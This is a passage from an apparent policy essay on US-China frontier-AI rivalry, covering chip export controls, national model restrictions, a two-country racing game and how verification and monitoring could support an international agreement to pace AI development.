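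So far, the United States has not used its chip controls to bargain for limits on Chinese models. *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman, 2026) describes the August 2025 deal that let Nvidia and AMD resume selling certain advanced chips to China in return for paying the US government 15% of the revenue. That December, the administration also approved sales of the more powerful H200. Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that Trump did not seem to have received anything from China for this approval, and that he had won a trade truce six weeks earlier without offering chips. The two governments then kept chip controls out of their AI talks in September 2026. The controls may still give Washington leverage.

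### The case against relying on them

The most direct objection is that national restrictions do not bind rival developers abroad. The Atlantic Council article says that restrictions on only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google "accomplish little" if Chinese laboratories can fill the gap from outside US jurisdiction. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) points out that even the US review framework exempts Chinese open models.

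The Chinese laboratory Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order against Anthropic and advertised it as a model without borders. Graylin and Rosenwasser see this as a response to American policy. The order gave Z.ai a selling point and perhaps affected the release date, but it cannot have prompted Z.ai to build the model, because training it would have taken longer than a day.

When the concern is a single dangerous model, defenders of the restrictions can rightly reply that rivals matter less while they are months behind. But that lag doesn't solve the problem an agreement would address, which is that developers everywhere keep building stronger models.

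Allies also hedge by developing their own AI. Kerry writes that some 46 governments are funding about 135 AI projects of their own, and he blames the June order for strengthening these ambitions. Japan's Sakana, for instance, advertised a model as having frontier capability without the risk of export controls. But the trend began before the order. Chavez (2026), in *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft*, counted roughly 40 such projects in 2024 and nearly 130 by January 2026. He attributes the growth partly to tariff disputes and doubts about American commitments.

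Most of these projects will not produce a frontier model, and many run on American chips. But if even a few succeed, a later agreement will have to cover more countries, and the United States will have less to offer them.

A rival can also impose its own restrictions. AsiaOne describes China's October draft as Beijing's latest move to limit transfers of technology it considers vital to its competition with Washington. Beijing has also restricted purchases. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that after the United States allowed limited sales of H200 chips, Chinese officials discouraged laboratories from buying them, to create demand for domestic chips. They take this as a sign that China is not racing as hard as it can, but China could equally be preparing for a longer race in which American controls no longer matter.

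Copying another country's export restrictions could still make an agreement easier. Two governments that already license exports of large models have officials who do this work, and they have definitions and records that they could later align.

The final objection is that the restricting state does not limit itself. Chatham House wrote in July that restricting models just before release does nothing to slow frontier development. Shortly before the September talks, Chinese state television said in a post, quoted by the Center for American Progress, that if the United States wants to discuss rules, it must first prove that they are "equally effective against its own companies".

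Treasury Secretary Bessent says the United States cannot pause "because the Chinese won't pause". The newsletter author mtslive questions this reasoning in *America First*, arguing that if only American companies can reach the frontier, perhaps the United States could slow down alone.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to compare a pause in frontier development by the leader alone with a joint pause. Gan assumes a follower that is six months behind and learns much of what it knows from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to learn from it and takes 12 months to catch up. In the model, a 12-month pause by the leader alone reduces the chance of a global catastrophe from 80% to 29%, nearly as much as a joint pause of the same length (27%). These percentages come from a deliberately alarming scenario and are not forecasts, but the comparison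 is still useful. By this account, a leader can exercise some restraint without an agreement, but it loses its lead if it holds back for more than a year.

### A two-state example

A small game shows why the conditions attached to a penalty matter. Two countries, A and B, each decide whether to limit their development of frontier AI or race. If both limit, each gets a payoff of 3. If one races alone, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 1.

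Without a penalty, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0). Both therefore race and get 1, although both would prefer 3. The table shows three ways of adding a penalty of 2, with A's result first in each cell.

| | No penalty | A penalizes B whatever B does | A penalizes B only if B races | Each country pays if it races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
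| Both limit | 3, 3 | 3, 1 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Only A races | 4, 0 | 4, −2 | 4, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only B races | 0, 4 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both race | 1, 1 | 1, −1 | 1, −1 | −1, −1 |
| What happens | Both race | Both race | A races, B limits | Both limit |

An unconditional penalty lowers B's payoff without changing its choice. B still does better by racing, getting 2 instead of 1 if A limits and −1 instead of −2 if A races. American chip controls work roughly like this, because a Chinese company faces them whether or not China limits its models.

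If only B is penalized for racing, B does better by limiting, whether A limits (3 instead of 2) or races (0 instead of −1). But A faces no penalty, so it races and gets 4. B ends up with 0, less than the 1 it had when both were racing, so it has a strong reason to escape the penalty. If B builds its own chip industry and thereby cuts the penalty from 2 to ½, racing becomes its better choice again.

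When the penalty applies to both countries, each gets more by limiting, whatever the other does. However, someone has to impose the penalty on A, and A's own government is unlikely to do so without a binding commitment. B could impose it by withholding something A needs, such as rare earths. The example also assumes that everyone can see who is racing. A country that races secretly gains 1 and risks losing 2, so the other side must catch it more than half the time to deter it.

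An agreement could work without a separate penalty if the honest country can restart its own program in time. The cheater would then get a payoff of 4 if undetected and 1 if caught, so a chance of detection above one in three would deter it. Gan gets a similar figure, about 32%, from more detailed payoffs.

### What the example leaves out

The example treats chip controls as a fine, but their supporters value them mainly for slowing the rival down. If B cannot build a strong model without A's chips, racing alone might be worth much less to B than 4. An unconditional control could then change B's choice. The best evidence for this would be a rival giving up the race, which China has not done.

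A pause may also become harder to police over time. In Gan's model, both countries keep building data centers during the pause, so a country that cheats later can advance faster, and the other has less time to notice and respond. The time the follower needs to catch up falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. Inspectors therefore have to find cheating sooner, which costs more. With Gan's numbers, the necessary monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes the agreement not worth having from the start. Gan made up the national payoffs, so the exact months mean little, but the trend is plausible.

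Treating the payoffs as fixed leaves out how much governments fear losing control of AI. If A and B came to think that racing alone was worth only 2, because of the danger to themselves, each would limit if it expected the other to limit, but would still race if it expected the other to race. They would then need reassurance more than penalties. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds that this situation becomes possible when governments consider losing control harmful enough. In its model, the temptation to race is greatest when the two countries are nearly level. When one is well ahead, the leader may prefer to pause while the other keeps racing to catch up, so neither situation is ideal for negotiation.

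Finally, real governments each make more than one choice, and they have to deal with allies, open-weight models and companies that have their own plans. American chipmakers often point out that a penalty also harms the country that imposes it.

### How restrictions could become steps toward an agreement

National restrictions cannot replace an international agreement, but they could help to produce one. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would build on existing chip controls and resemble the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. An international agency would help countries align their domestic rules and monitor them, using the penalties and expertise that governments already have. Whether countries reach such an agreement depends largely on how governments design their controls now.

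**Shared thresholds.** The Diffusion Rule and China's draft both used a threshold of 10^26 training operations to decide which exports need a license. An agreement would have to specify which models need testing or may not be trained. The two governments would also have to agree on what counts as a security threat. The Chinese state television post called for a distinction between "a genuine security threat" and mere technological competition. The Center for American Progress recommends that the two governments start with a narrow definition of such a threat and expand it later.

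The same thresholds would have to bind American companies. The Chinese post asked Washington to publish its rules and subject its companies to outside audits. The Center for American Progress thinks the United States has mostly met this demand. That assessment is too generous, because the federal review framework is still secret and the audits the Center cites, under an Illinois law, do not begin until January 2028. Washington would give up little by publishing most of the framework, and doing so would make its requests to Beijing more credible.

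The American and Chinese governments could use their new incident channel to give advance notice of restrictions as well as to report accidents. If each explained a new control before imposing it, the other would be less likely to mistake a response to one faulty model for the start of a wider embargo. They could not always share every detail. The United States, for example, could not have described the Fable 5 jailbreak to China before Anthropic had fixed it, but it could have said that the order was temporary and explained what would end it.

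Chavez suggests giving allies practical rights to switch suppliers and clearer terms on when Washington may suspend access. Hospitals and ministries would then have less reason to avoid American models altogether. If Beijing shared what it learns when Chinese companies register open releases, other governments would have some time to prepare.

BIS could offer to relax restrictions on a rival in return for changes in its conduct. It already waives certain license requirements for countries that adopt equivalent controls, and it ended the June order in return for promises from Anthropic. The United States might license better chips for Chinese data centers that accept monitoring and keep their training runs under an agreed limit. American developers would have to accept the same limit and monitoring. Otherwise only China would have a reason to stop, as in the example where A penalizes B only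 if B races.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants the United States to seek coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls". The controls can give China an incentive to agree if this means keeping them only until China accepts a verified limit, but not if it means keeping them whatever China does. Beijing seems to have understood it the second way. After an earlier essay in which Amodei proposed both cooperation and continued chip restrictions, China's foreign ministry complained of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026).

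Allies are starting to coordinate, but without offering China relief. In November the United States and eight partners agreed to identify and safeguard AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks from China (EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026)). Such a group can make controls harder to evade and the threat behind an offer of relief more serious. Its members would also have to agree on the offer, because a Dutch or Japanese company may make the machine that China wants.

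Monitoring is the hardest part of an agreement to settle. Amodei has proposed placing outside evaluators in each frontier company with access similar to an employee's, which he calls the key step for verifying any promise about the pace of development. American evaluators in American companies could reassure the US government, but the Chinese government would probably want its own experts or a neutral body to see the evidence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) treats it as an open question whether states would accept the monitoring an agreement needs.

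Governments could begin with something easier to check, such as the number of advanced chips in declared data centers, and grant limited relief in return. They would also need to say in advance what would end the relief. If the relief depends on a share of chip sales or progress in an unrelated trade dispute, China will have no more reason to limit its models than it has now.
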